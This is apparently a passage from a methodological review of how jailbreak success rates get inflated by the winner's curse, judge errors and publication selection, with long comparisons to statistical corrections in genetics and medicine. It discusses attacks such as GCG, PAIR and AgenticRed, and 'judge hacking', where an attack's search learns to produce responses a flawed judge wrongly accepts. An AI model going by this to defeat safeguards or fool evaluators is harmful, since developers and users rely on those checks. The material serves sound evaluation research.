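A breeder who picks unusually large animals as parents should expect smaller offspring, because part of the parents' size came from circumstances they don't pass on. In Hu and Tang's version, R = h²S, where S is the best candidate's measured lead over the average candidate of its round, R is its expected real lead, and h² is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the true success rates of a jailbreak's variants vary about as much as the noise, h² is one half, so about six points of a 12-point lead are luck. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

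The equation assumes new test items in every round, but these programs reused the same ones. The excess of accuracy on the reused items over held-out accuracy grew during the first rounds. After 11 to 20 rounds, it averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, adjusted for the starting instruction's error. A team that refines one jailbreak template on 50 requests is in a similar position to the programs with 64 items, but the tasks are too different to assume the same 7-point excess.

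GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 validation items, its own scores showed an 18.8-point improvement on a banking task, but the real gain was 1.2 points. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite in their own loops, but these didn't improve the final results. Testing the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

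Fang and colleagues found an average fall near zero in matched reproductions. These also reuse the original requests, so there could still be some selection bias that only new requests would reveal.

Many attacks, including GCG in its usual form and PAIR, search for a separate prompt for each request. An attacker could run the same search on any other request, so fitting a prompt closely to one test request isn't harmful overfitting. Only choices shared by all requests can overfit the test set, such as the template, the number of steps or the instructions to the model that writes the prompts.

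Tuning on a test set doesn't always lead to a lower success rate on other sets. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes attack systems that an automated process designed and selected for their performance on HarmBench. These systems kept a 100% success rate on two other sets of requests, AdvBench and ClearHarm, which is good evidence that they had learned something about the target models rather than about the HarmBench requests. The evidence would be stronger if both new sets were clearly harder, but AdvBench is known for simple and repetitive requests.

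Defences can also be tuned to a test. R2D2 is a model trained to resist GCG, an attack that tries to make the target begin its response with a particular phrase. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 also resists other attacks that aim for such phrases fairly well, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them much less. A low success rate for GCG on R2D2 is therefore weak evidence of its safety against other methods.

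### Attacks guided by a judge

Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, and the same judge may then score the result. This is hard to classify, because a real attacker can use a judge too. The search may find real weaknesses in the target, or it may find responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Both raise the reported rate equally, and the judge's verdicts alone can't distinguish them.

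Testing on new requests doesn't solve this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows why in a different setting, where analysts often use one predictive model to choose a policy and another to estimate how well it will work. Fitting the two models on separate halves of the data removes the winner's curse if their errors are random, but not if both models make the same systematic errors. In a simulation of refugee placement in cities, designed so that no policy could beat random placement, the usual methods still reported employment gains of about 60%.

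A judge with a consistent blind spot has the same effect. An attack that has become good at producing confident nonsense the judge accepts will have a high success rate on new requests too. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the blind spot.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term "explicit judge hacking" for using verdicts to guide a search, and "implicit judge hacking" for the build-up of false positives over many tries. Neither term implies an intent to fool the judge. The study's example of the explicit kind is a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve the text it adds to the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one only 48% of the time under this attack, compared with 64% under ordinary GCG. Across the attacks whose searches the team tracked, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the search went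 on.

This is weak evidence that some searches mainly learn to satisfy the judge. People labelled only responses that another judge had already accepted, so their ratings can't show whether the search produced more real successes. Judges also did badly without any search. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama's responses to unaltered requests, in a sample that was half harmful and half harmless.

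Scoring an attack with the same judge that guided its search doesn't always produce a higher success rate. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the language model that guided PAIR's search also served as a final judge and gave PAIR a mean success rate of 20.7%, while a classifier that had no part in the search gave 46.0%. The two judges have different standards, so the 20.7% could still be somewhat inflated. The team advises using a separate judge for the final score where possible and disclosing any overlap.

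*MT-JailBench* (2026) tests attacks that take several turns of conversation. It compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. The rates fell most for two attacks whose own judges were permissive. But requiring agreement usually lowers a rate even when the original judge was right, so the drops don't measure only the original judges' errors.

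Human labels on the final attack's responses are more direct evidence. Five people assessed 200 AgenticRed responses, and about 9% of those that the HarmBench judge accepted were not real successes. If the sample is representative, the very high success rates of these systems can't have come mainly from responses the judge wrongly accepted.

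## How genetics corrects estimates chosen for being large

Geneticists face the winner's curse on a much larger scale than jailbreak researchers. They test up to millions of genetic variants at once, report the ones with the strongest results, and often measure those again in other people. The field therefore has statistical corrections and a long record of replications to test them on.

### Genome-wide association studies

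A genome-wide association study tests variants, which are places where DNA differs between people, to find those associated with a trait such as height. At each variant, a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of the less common version. Researchers fit a line relating the trait to the number of copies, and the slope is the estimated effect. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a z-score, which lies between about −2 and 2 for 95% of variants that have no effect.

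Testing a million such variants at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would give 50,000 false positives. Researchers therefore require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, a z-score beyond 5.45 in either direction, and report effects for the variants that pass.

Suppose a variant has a true z-score of 4, meaning that its score would average 4 over many studies of the same size. It passes only when chance adds at least 1.45, which happens in about 7% of studies. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, give the average score in those studies as

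average passing score = μ + φ(c − μ) / [1 − Φ(c − μ)],

where μ is the true score, c is the threshold, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With μ = 4 and c = 5.45, the second term is 0.139 / 0.0735 = 1.9. The variant will read about 5.9 on average when it passes, almost half too large. A variant with a true score of 6 passes 71% of the time and reads only 8% too large.

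Real studies show the same bias. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Zöllner and Pritchard, 2007) cites a review of 301 studies of 25 locations in the genome suspected of affecting disease. For 24 of the 25, the first study reported a larger effect than later studies found. *The projack* describes ten variants from a psoriasis study with about 2,750 participants, all of which had smaller effects in a replication with 10,000 people.

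### Conditional likelihood

One correction uses the fact that the variant passed. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the true score that makes the observed score most probable. Conditional likelihood picks the one that makes it most probable among scores that pass:

conditional likelihood of μ = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)],

where z is the observed score. The denominator is the study's power, the probability that a variant with true score μ passes in either direction. Small values of μ have low power, so dividing by it raises their likelihood and pulls the estimate towards zero. The maximum lies where the average passing score equals the observed score, so an observed 5.9 becomes 4.0. The table gives the result for other scores at the same threshold.

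| Observed z-score | Corrected z-score |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 |

This method needs only the score, its standard error and the threshold, so it works even for a single variant. But close to the threshold, the correction is very large and very sensitive to noise. A variant with a true score of 4 often passes by a small margin, and the correction then reduces its score almost to zero. Over all the studies in which it passes, its corrected score averages only about 3. For a variant with no effect, the corrected score is too large, because it never reaches zero.

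Adjusting the formula cannot fix this completely. Xu, Craiu and Sun prove that no estimate calculated from a passing result alone is right on average for every true effect. They also say the corrected estimates vary too much to be useful for planning. In one of Zöllner and Pritchard's simulations, a replication needed 1,261 people, but the sample sizes calculated from corrected effects ranged from about 500 to about 100,000.

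### Normal shrinkage and the two-group model

Shrinkage methods also use information about other variants. The simplest version assumes that true effects follow a normal curve centred on zero with variance τ², and that each estimate has an error variance of σ². The expected true effect is then

corrected effect = τ² / (τ² + σ²) × observed effect.

The fraction is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. Hu and Tang call it h² in their version of the breeder's equation. If τ² is three times σ², the fraction is 3/4, so an observed score of 6 becomes 4.5. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, use the same assumptions to forecast the score in a replication. For a second study of equal size, the forecast is 4.5, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 7.1. The range is wide because it includes both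 the noise in the second study and the uncertainty about the true effect.

This formula doesn't use the reporting threshold. Among all variants that scored 6, the average true score is 4.5 whether the researchers report everything above 5 or only scores above 5.45. But that average is correct only if the assumed distribution of effects is right, and a single normal curve fits poorly when most variants have no effect.

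The two-group model, also known as a spike-and-slab prior, allows for this. A share of the variants has an effect of exactly zero, and the others have effects drawn from a wider distribution. If that distribution is normal with variance τ², then

corrected effect = P(real | z) × τ² / (τ² + σ²) × observed effect,

where P(real | z) is the probability that a variant with score z has a real effect. Bayes' rule gives this probability from the share of real effects and from how common the score is in each group.

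Suppose one variant in a thousand has a real effect, and the true scores of those variants have a standard deviation of 3. A variant with an observed score of 3 then has a 1.8% probability of having a real effect, and the correction reduces its score to 0.05. A variant with a score of 6 almost certainly has a real effect, and its score is reduced only to 5.4. A correction that assumed a single normal distribution for all true scores, with the same overall variance, would shrink the 6 to 0.05 as well.

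The share of real effects is hard to know, and the model over-corrects borderline results if the assumed share is too low and under-corrects them if it is too high. Xu, Craiu and Sun therefore treat the share as uncertain and average the results from one confident and one sceptical assumption about it. They also condition on the variant having passed the significance threshold. In their simulations, this gave less variable estimates than conditional likelihood and did better in studies with low power. With only one or a few reported variants, though, the corrected estimate for a borderline result depends heavily on the prior assumption.

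### Tweedie's formula

With results for enough variants, researchers can avoid choosing a distribution of true effects. If every z-score has normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true score is

corrected score = z + (d/dz) log p(z),

where p(z) is the density of all the observed scores, including those that didn't pass. The second term is the slope of the logarithm of that density. High scores are usually rarer than slightly lower ones, so the slope is negative and the correction is downward. This makes sense because a score of 6 could be a true 5 with good luck or a true 7 with bad luck, and there are more true 5s to begin with. If the density halves with each extra point of z, the slope is −0.69 and a score of 6 becomes 5.3.

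Normal shrinkage is a special case of Tweedie's formula. When true scores follow a normal curve centred on zero with variance τ², observed scores follow one with variance τ² + 1, and the slope of their log density is −z / (τ² + 1). Adding this slope to z gives z × τ² / (τ² + 1). The formula is named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) reports that Herbert Robbins credited him with suggesting it in a letter.

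If the density were known exactly, no other method would have a lower average squared error over all variants. But researchers have to estimate it from the data, and the estimate is worst in the far tails, which contain few scores but all the reported variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) reports that the original version sometimes failed to lower large effect estimates in real data. Neighbouring variants often have similar scores because people inherit them together, and a cluster of similar scores can look like a bump in the density, which gives the slope the wrong sign. The team got somewhat better results by forcing the estimated density to keep falling in the tails.

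### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the winner's curse by repeating the selection on simulated data. In the version that Tan and colleagues describe, a computer treats the measured scores as if they were the true ones and adds new random noise to each. It then finds the top simulated score and records how far this exceeds the measured score it came from. After many repetitions,

estimated bias = average of (top simulated score − measured score of the same variant).

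Subtracting the estimated bias from the real top score gives the corrected score. The same procedure corrects the scores at every other rank. Forde and colleagues' version simulates only one new score per variant and smooths the resulting biases with a curve, which makes it fast enough for millions of variants.

The bootstrap needs the scores and standard errors of all the candidates, but it doesn't need a threshold or an assumed distribution of true effects. It tends to correct too little when the true effects are close together, because measurement error spreads the scores out and makes the top few look further apart than they are. For ten equally good candidates with independent errors, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, but the bootstrap would subtract only about 1.09 on average.

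Correlated errors instead make the correction too large. They reduce the real bias, as they do for jailbreak variants tested on the same requests, but a bootstrap that adds independent noise to each score does not account for this. Researchers who have the original data can avoid the problem by resampling whole people, which preserves the correlations between genetic variants.

Geneticists can also select variants in each resampled group and measure their effects in the people left out of it. *BR-squared* applied a bootstrap, which resamples the original data, to studies of psoriasis and a blood-sugar measure, and this reduced the estimated effect by more than half for many variants. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so replicating those variants' effects would take more than four times as many people as the original estimates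 implied.

### A fresh replication sample

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen variants again in new people, much like retesting a winning jailbreak on new requests. This works without knowing the threshold or the distribution of effects. Researchers need to report every variant they retest, because choosing the best of them would bring the bias back.

Collecting a second sample is expensive, and splitting the first makes both halves less precise. Many teams therefore average the two estimates, which brings back part of the bias. Zhong and Prentice (2008) developed corrections for selected effects in *Bias reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios*. Forde and colleagues report that the best of these corrections is nearly unbiased for a combined estimate unless power is very low.

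A replication sample can also be too small to show whether the original findings hold. Rahman, Frkatović-Hodžić and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic landscape of adult executive function reveals a cell-type-specific developmental origin*, found nine locations in the genome associated with a test of task-switching in 84,238 people. Four of the nine reached p < 0.05 in a second sample of 9,932. The paper states that all nine were expected to, but its reported effects and standard errors imply that only four or five would, even without any winner's curse. The five misses are therefore little evidence against the original findings.

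### How well the corrections predict replication

Palmer and Pe'er tested conditional likelihood on published results in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (2017). They collected 332 papers on measured traits such as height, 100 of which had the information and study design they needed. Studies in these 100 papers had tried to replicate associations at 1,652 separate locations in the genome. For each location, Palmer and Pe'er corrected the original effect and calculated the probability that the replication would reach p < 0.05. They then added up the probabilities to get the expected number of replications.

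The uncorrected effects predicted 1,498 successful replications, the corrected effects predicted 888, and 793 occurred. The winner's curse accounts for most of the apparent failures, but the remaining gap of 95 is far too large to be due to chance.

Much of that gap seems to come from poor reporting. Among the 87 papers that used people of the same continental ancestry in both samples, 48 reported only the total size of the replication sample, although some variants had data for only part of it. This made the replications look more statistically powerful than they were. The other 39 papers reported the correct sample size for each variant. For the 707 locations in those papers, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications, and 457 occurred. With a stricter threshold for success, they predicted 316, and 304 occurred.

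The match is impressive, but it is between totals, so errors for individual variants can cancel out. Too many of the 100 papers did better or worse than predicted for chance to explain the differences. Most of the replications were also part of the original papers, and Palmer and Pe'er warn that independent teams might succeed much less often.

Forde and colleagues tested how accurately corrected estimates matched individual effects. For each of three traits, they split the UK Biobank, a large collection of British health and genetic data, into two random halves of about 166,000 people each. They selected variants and corrected their estimated effects in one half, compared the results with the estimates from the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives the estimated mean squared error, multiplied by 100,000, for body mass index (BMI) and height. Lower values mean more accurate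 estimates.

| Method | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 |
| Conditional likelihood (maximum) | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 |
| Tweedie's formula, falling tails | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 |

Conditional likelihood was worse than no correction in all four tests, mainly because it over-corrected variants just above the threshold. Using the mean of the likelihood curve instead of its peak worked better, but beat the uncorrected effects in only one test. The bootstrap lowered the error by 40% on average. These results don't contradict Palmer and Pe'er's, since a method can predict the number of replications well while estimating individual effects poorly.

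The third trait, type 2 diabetes, had very few independent signals. In one half, 31 variants passed the threshold, but most had larger estimated effects in the other half, and every correction made the estimates worse. The variants were probably close together on the genome and shared the same chance error. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on the bootstrap or on methods like Tweedie's formula.

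### When the second study measures a different effect

Splitting one group of people at random is the easiest test of a correction, because the true effects are the same in both halves. Effects can differ between populations, because a reported variant often doesn't influence the trait itself and is only inherited along with a nearby variant that does. If the two are inherited together less often in another population, the reported variant's apparent effect will be smaller there, even if the original estimate was exactly right.

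Palmer and Pe'er found 13 papers, with 385 locations, that selected variants in people of one continental ancestry and retested them in people of another. Corrected effects still predicted too many replications for these papers, especially for the variants that should have been easiest to replicate. Palmer and Pe'er attribute this to differences in which variants people inherit together. But only four of the 13 papers reported correct sample sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from ancestry.

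Zou and colleagues add a term for effects that are peculiar to the first study. If these have variance ν², the forecast for a second study of the same size becomes

expected replication effect = τ² / (τ² + ν² + σ²) × observed effect.

With τ² = 3, ν² = 2 and σ² = 1, an observed score of 6 should fall to 3 in the replication, compared with 4.5 if ν² were zero. A larger first study reduces σ² but leaves ν² unchanged. Researchers can't estimate ν² from the first study alone, because they can't distinguish an effect specific to that study from a general one until someone measures it elsewhere.

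For one study of height, the winner's curse alone explained the replication results well. For a study of height in African American women, only 18% of the variants replicated, and most of the results lay outside the 95% range that the winner's curse predicted. Adding the study-specific term gave a much better fit. However, the team estimated that term from the replication results, so the better fit doesn't show that the model could have predicted them. The term also doesn't identify why the studies differed, which could be ancestry, a technical difference, or something else.

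Such failures also occur in laboratory animals. *Genome-Wide Association Study in Two Cohorts* compared two groups from the same line of crossbred mice. None of the findings on how much the mice moved replicated at p < 0.05, although the power to replicate them was almost 100% in simulations. Those simulations used uncorrected effect sizes, so the winner's curse may explain part of the failure.

Changing the measuring method does less harm if the new method tracks the old one closely. In *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery*, Alipanahi, Hormozdiari and colleagues (2020) trained a model to grade eye photographs for a sign of glaucoma. Its grades correlated at about 0.9 with experts' grades. Using the model's grades, the team replicated all 22 genetic locations from an earlier study of Europeans. A regression comparing the effects in the two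 studies had a slope of 0.983, where 1 would mean equal effects.

### What the corrections depend on

Genetics has had four advantages that make these corrections work:

1. **Known standard errors.** Every method except a fresh sample uses the size of the noise to decide how far to lower an estimate. Forecasting a replication also requires the precision of the second study. When Palmer and Pe'er put the overall sample size in place of the correct one for each variant in their 39 good papers, the predictions no longer fitted.
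2. **A known threshold.** Conditional likelihood needs the exact rule that decided which variants to report. Genetics has a conventional threshold, and Palmer and Pe'er excluded papers that hadn't applied a strict one.
3. **Results for every variant tested.** Tweedie's formula and the bootstrap need the losers as well as the winners, whereas most jailbreak papers report one chosen configuration. Reporting is far from perfect in genetics too. At least 58% of the 332 papers lacked the minimum information needed to back up their claims of replication, and only 12% ended up in the group where prediction and result agreed.
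4. **The same quantity measured both times.** The methods correct for luck in the first measurement. If the population, the trait or the way of measuring it changes, the true effect may change too, and only data from the new setting can show by how much.

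## Publication selection and the corrections tried in replication research

Publication can inflate success rates across a literature even if every team reports its result honestly. A team whose attack did badly may drop the project, or a conference may reject the paper. Readers then see mostly the attacks that did well, and some of those did well partly by luck.

Suppose many teams each test an attack on their own set of 50 requests. Every attack has a true success rate of 75%, and teams publish only if they measure 80% or more. About 26% of the teams publish, and their reported rates average 82.5%. If someone then tests the published attacks on new requests, the average will be 75%. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

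| True rate | Teams that publish | Average published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 8% | 81.8% |
| 75% | 26% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 58% | 83.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 90.1% |

Attacks with true rates from 60% to 80% have nearly the same published average, so readers can infer little about an attack's true rate from a published 82%. The publication filter hardly affects very strong attacks. Larger tests make the filter more accurate. For example, on the 520 requests of AdvBench, fewer than 1% of teams with an attack whose true rate is 75% would measure 80% or more.

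### Evidence in jailbreak research

No study seems to have measured publication selection in jailbreak research directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, plausibly argues that successful new attacks are attractive to publish, while failed attacks and failed replications may never appear. There seems to be no record of the attacks that researchers tried and abandoned, so nobody can count them.

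Half of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* had published success rates of at least 90%. Publication selection could produce this pattern, but so could strong attacks on poorly defended models. The matched reproductions favour the second explanation, at least under the papers' own judges, because the success rates of these 15 attacks fell by only 3.2 percentage points on average. However, a set of requests that happened to be easy would have raised both the published and reproduced rates, so the small drop does not rule out selection for this kind of luck.

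The usual statistical tests for publication selection are hard to apply to jailbreak studies. The funnel plot, for example, sets each study's estimate against its standard error. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly around the same average as large ones. If unimpressive results are missing, the small studies will average higher. Many jailbreak papers give no standard errors, although readers can estimate them from the success rate and the number of requests. The larger problem is that each paper tests a different attack, often on a different target, so the studies have no common average to scatter around. The standard error of a success rate also shrinks as the rate approaches 100%, which would distort the plot even without selection.

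Other tests look for results clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance. Jailbreak papers have no such threshold, and few test for significance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their success rates more deeply, even counting simple measures such as precision and recall. Methods that account for variability were rarer still. To be published, an attack probably has to beat the success rate of its best competitor, which differs from paper to paper.

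Other fields have more direct evidence of publication selection. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of standard psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. The share of positive results was 96% in the standard papers and 44% in the Registered Reports. The gap is large, though some of it may come from researchers using Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Machine learning has few outlets for negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues for more of them, mentions one journal with little recent activity and a workshop at a major conference.

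### The opposite incentive in papers on defences

In a paper that proposes a defence, a low success rate is the desired result, so publication selection lowers the reported rates instead of raising them. Suppose a defence leaves an attack with a true success rate of 25%, and teams publish only if they measure 20% or less on 50 requests. The published rates will average 17.5%.

A team can also get a low rate by testing its defence against weak attacks. A larger test won't correct this, because the low rate comes from the choice of attacks and not from chance. A team that tested R2D2 only against GCG, the attack it was trained to resist, would report an accurate rate for GCG but mislead readers about how well R2D2 resists other attacks.

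In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured a similar problem in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 82 papers that compared a new method with a standard one, 76 reported that the new method did better, and 60 of those 76 used a weak version of the standard method. Some compared a fast, rough solution with a slow, very accurate one. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which beat the new method in seven. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. They have no figures for jailbreak defences, but researchers there have the same incentive to choose a weak comparison, because it makes the new method look better.

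Companies also choose which safety results to release. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests that their reports may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks they didn't run. In its audit of ten well-known models, seven had a directly reported success rate for a single attempt, but only two had one for 100 attempts. The missing results are the ones most likely to look bad, though they may be missing because of the cost of testing rather than a wish to hide anything.

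These incentives make it risky to compare success rates from attack papers with those from defence papers. An attack may have a high success rate in the paper that introduced it and a low one in later papers that use it to test a defence, even on the undefended model, because the later teams have little reason to tune it well. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the original rate was too high.

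### The significance filter

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, analyse what happens when journals or readers pay attention only to statistically significant results. They plotted more than a million z-scores from medical papers and found strikingly few between −2 and 2, where results are not significant. To measure the resulting bias, they use the

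exaggeration ratio = average size of the significant estimates / true size of the effect.

They prove that this ratio rises as statistical power falls. The ratio is 1.13 at 80% power (a true z-score of 2.8) and 2.5 at 17% power (a true z-score of 1). They also prove that when power is 50% or less, the usual 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

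Success rates themselves are not very susceptible to this problem. A true rate of 75% on 50 requests is about 12 standard errors above zero, so even a small test will detect it. In the worked example, selection raised the average only from 75% to 82.5%, a factor of 1.1. Unlike a treatment effect, a rate also can't exceed 100%.

Claims that one attack beats another are much more vulnerable to publication selection. Suppose a new attack really succeeds two percentage points more often than an old one, and a team tests each on a separate set of 50 requests. The standard error of the difference is about eight points. If teams publish whenever the new attack comes out ahead, the average published lead will be about seven points. If they publish only statistically significant leads, the average will be about 19 points. Testing both attacks on the same requests usually reduces the standard error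 and therefore the exaggeration.

Van Zwet and Cator propose shrinking the estimates with the same formula that geneticists use when they assume normally distributed effects. Raw estimates become more biased as the threshold for attention rises. Shrinkage removes this bias, but only if the assumed distribution of true effects is correct.

### Selection models

A selection model estimates how strongly publication depends on the result and then corrects for it. Hedges published an influential version in 1992. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, developed the approach further. They start with the distribution of estimates that a study would produce if every result appeared, and reweight it:

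density of a published estimate x = p(x) × f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ],

where θ is the true effect, f(x | θ) is the density of estimates without selection, p(x) is the probability of publishing an estimate x, and the denominator is the overall probability of publication for a study with that true effect. If p(x) is zero below a threshold and constant above it, this becomes the conditional likelihood that geneticists use.

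Estimating p(x) is hard because the unpublished studies are missing. Andrews and Kasy give two methods. The first compares the z-scores of original studies with those of their replications. If both studies measure the same effect with the same precision, and there is no selection, then an original score of 3 with a replication score of 1 should be as common as the reverse. If it is 30 times as common, then a score of 3 is 30 times as likely to be published as a score of 1. The second method uses only the original papers. It compares small studies with large ones and assumes that study size is unrelated to the true effect.

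They applied both methods to 18 economics experiments and 73 psychology experiments that other teams had replicated. The table shows the estimated chance of publication for non-significant results, relative to results significant at the 5% level.

| Field and result | Estimate from replications | Estimate from original papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
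| Psychology, significant at 10% but not 5% | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring because they rest on different assumptions. But the estimates are imprecise, and they also reflect how the replicators chose which findings to test. The economics project, for example, deliberately picked a significant finding from each paper, so part of the apparent selection happened after publication.

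The correction is large near the threshold and tiny far above it. Using the selection estimated from the economics replications, a z-score of 2.0 becomes about 0.3, a score of 2.5 becomes about 1.7, and a score of 4 barely changes. Andrews and Kasy report that the corrected effects tracked the economics replications "fairly well". The 95% intervals of two of the 18 studies included zero before correction, and 12 did afterwards. In psychology, the corrected effects matched the replications well for studies with low z-scores but less well for those with high ones. Since the method hardly changes high scores, it can't account for any large falls among them. Andrews and Kasy also used the replications to estimate the selection, so the corrected effects are not fully independent predictions of the replication results.

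The symmetry argument also gives a rough check on jailbreak papers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 14 attacks scored higher in reproduction than in the original paper and 14 scored lower, whereas strong selection should have produced more falls than rises. This may be the closest thing the field has to a direct test of publication selection, but it is weak because Andrews and Kasy's method requires a new sample and these reproductions reused the old requests. Attacks that fell short also received extra repairs, which made rises more likely.

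Standardised re-evaluations are even less suitable for the method, which assumes that replicators publish whatever they find. Andrews and Kasy warn that this assumption can fail if replications appear only when they "debunk" earlier results. A team that builds a stricter benchmark has a more striking paper if well-known attacks do badly on it.

### Priors built from past trials

A selection model is meant to reconstruct the missing results. Another approach is to estimate how large true effects usually are in similar studies and shrink each new result accordingly. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) did this in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, using 23,747 randomised clinical trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. They took one main result from each trial and fitted the z-scores with a mixture of four normal distributions centred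 on zero. Each observed z-score is a true score plus noise with a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from each component's variance gives the distribution of true scores.

They estimated that the median trial had only 13% power, and that 88% of trials had less than the 80% power that designers usually aim for. A trial with 13% power that reaches significance would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. But a significant result is more likely to come from a trial with higher power. After accounting for this, they found that a result just at the 5% threshold typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7.

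Their shrinkage estimate is

corrected effect = standard error × expected true z-score, given the observed z-score.

The fitted distribution reduces an observed score of 1.96 by 37%, to about 1.2, and a score of 4 to about 3.2. This method doesn't require information about what other results the trial's authors could have reported, but it treats the new trial as typical of the collection.

An estimate with a z-score of 1.96 could lose a third of its size or only 13%, depending on which past trials it is compared with. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) fitted the same kind of prior to 178 late-stage, placebo-controlled drug trials. These trials usually test treatments that have already looked promising, and their true effects tend to be larger relative to the noise. With this prior, the estimate needs dividing by only 1.15, which gives the 13%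 cut.

A prior built from published results will also be too optimistic if those results were selectively published. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) tested for such selection in the Cochrane trials, using a method that combines shrinkage with a correction for selection. Its estimates were consistent with no selection, and with a selection ratio of at most two or three. With the correction, the method used only 6,119 of the 23,551 z-scores and gave much wider intervals. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable evidence that selection in their field is mild.

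### Predicted and unexplained falls in replications of single studies

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of several hundred psychologists, published replications of 100 studies from three leading journals, and newspapers treated the results as a crisis. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and 83% of the effect estimates were smaller than the originals.

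*Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (Hung and Fithian, 2019) shows that selection alone could produce figures like these. If every study has a true z-score of 1 and only significant originals are published, about 83% of perfect replications will fail to find a significant effect in the same direction, even though fewer than 1% of the original claims had the direction wrong.

After adjusting the psychology results for selection, they estimate that 35% of the true effects were smaller in the replication, compared with 83% of the raw estimates, and that 22% were smaller by at least a quarter. The data clearly showed a change in the true effect for about 11% of the studies. The effects in the rest may also have changed somewhat, because many of the studies were too small to detect a moderate difference. Selection therefore explains most of the 83% figure, but the true effect still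 fell in a substantial minority of studies.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with another method. After a harsh adjustment for selection, the original studies still gave more significant findings than the replications did. The paper suggests possible reasons, including chance, differences in participants or equipment, stronger selection than the adjustment allowed for, and replicators who wanted a negative result.

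In the largest recent project, which covers much more than psychology, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). About 49% of the papers replicated, close to the rate of roughly half that they report for earlier projects, including the 2018 replications by Camerer and colleagues of experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. But the effects shrank more than in the earlier projects, where replication effects were about half as large as the originals on average. Here the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replications were large enough that low power can't explain much of this.

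On a rough calculation, the significance filter accounts for about half of that fall from 0.25 to 0.10. The median original study had 206 participants. If the true correlation is 0.10, significant results from studies of that size average about 0.18. The real share could be quite different, because the studies varied widely in size and the filter inflates results more in smaller ones. The fall was much smaller when the team used existing datasets, from 0.13 to 0.10, than when it collected new data, from 0.28 to 0.11.

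In the wider programme behind these replications, rerunning the original code on the original data usually gave the same result, but only about one claim in three survived when independent analysts reworked the data (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*). Similarly, matched reproductions of jailbreak results mostly agree with the original papers, but re-evaluations under new procedures often don't.

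Many results in laboratory medicine have also failed to replicate. The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments on animals and human cells held up when a team repeated them.

### Corrected meta-analyses against large replications

Combining many studies in a meta-analysis reduces noise, but it doesn't remove any publication selection in the literature. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven et al., 2020) matched 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large replications on the same topics. The replicating laboratories had registered their plans in advance, so their results are largely free of publication selection. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication for 12 of the 15 topics, and the meta-analytic effects were nearly three times as large on average.

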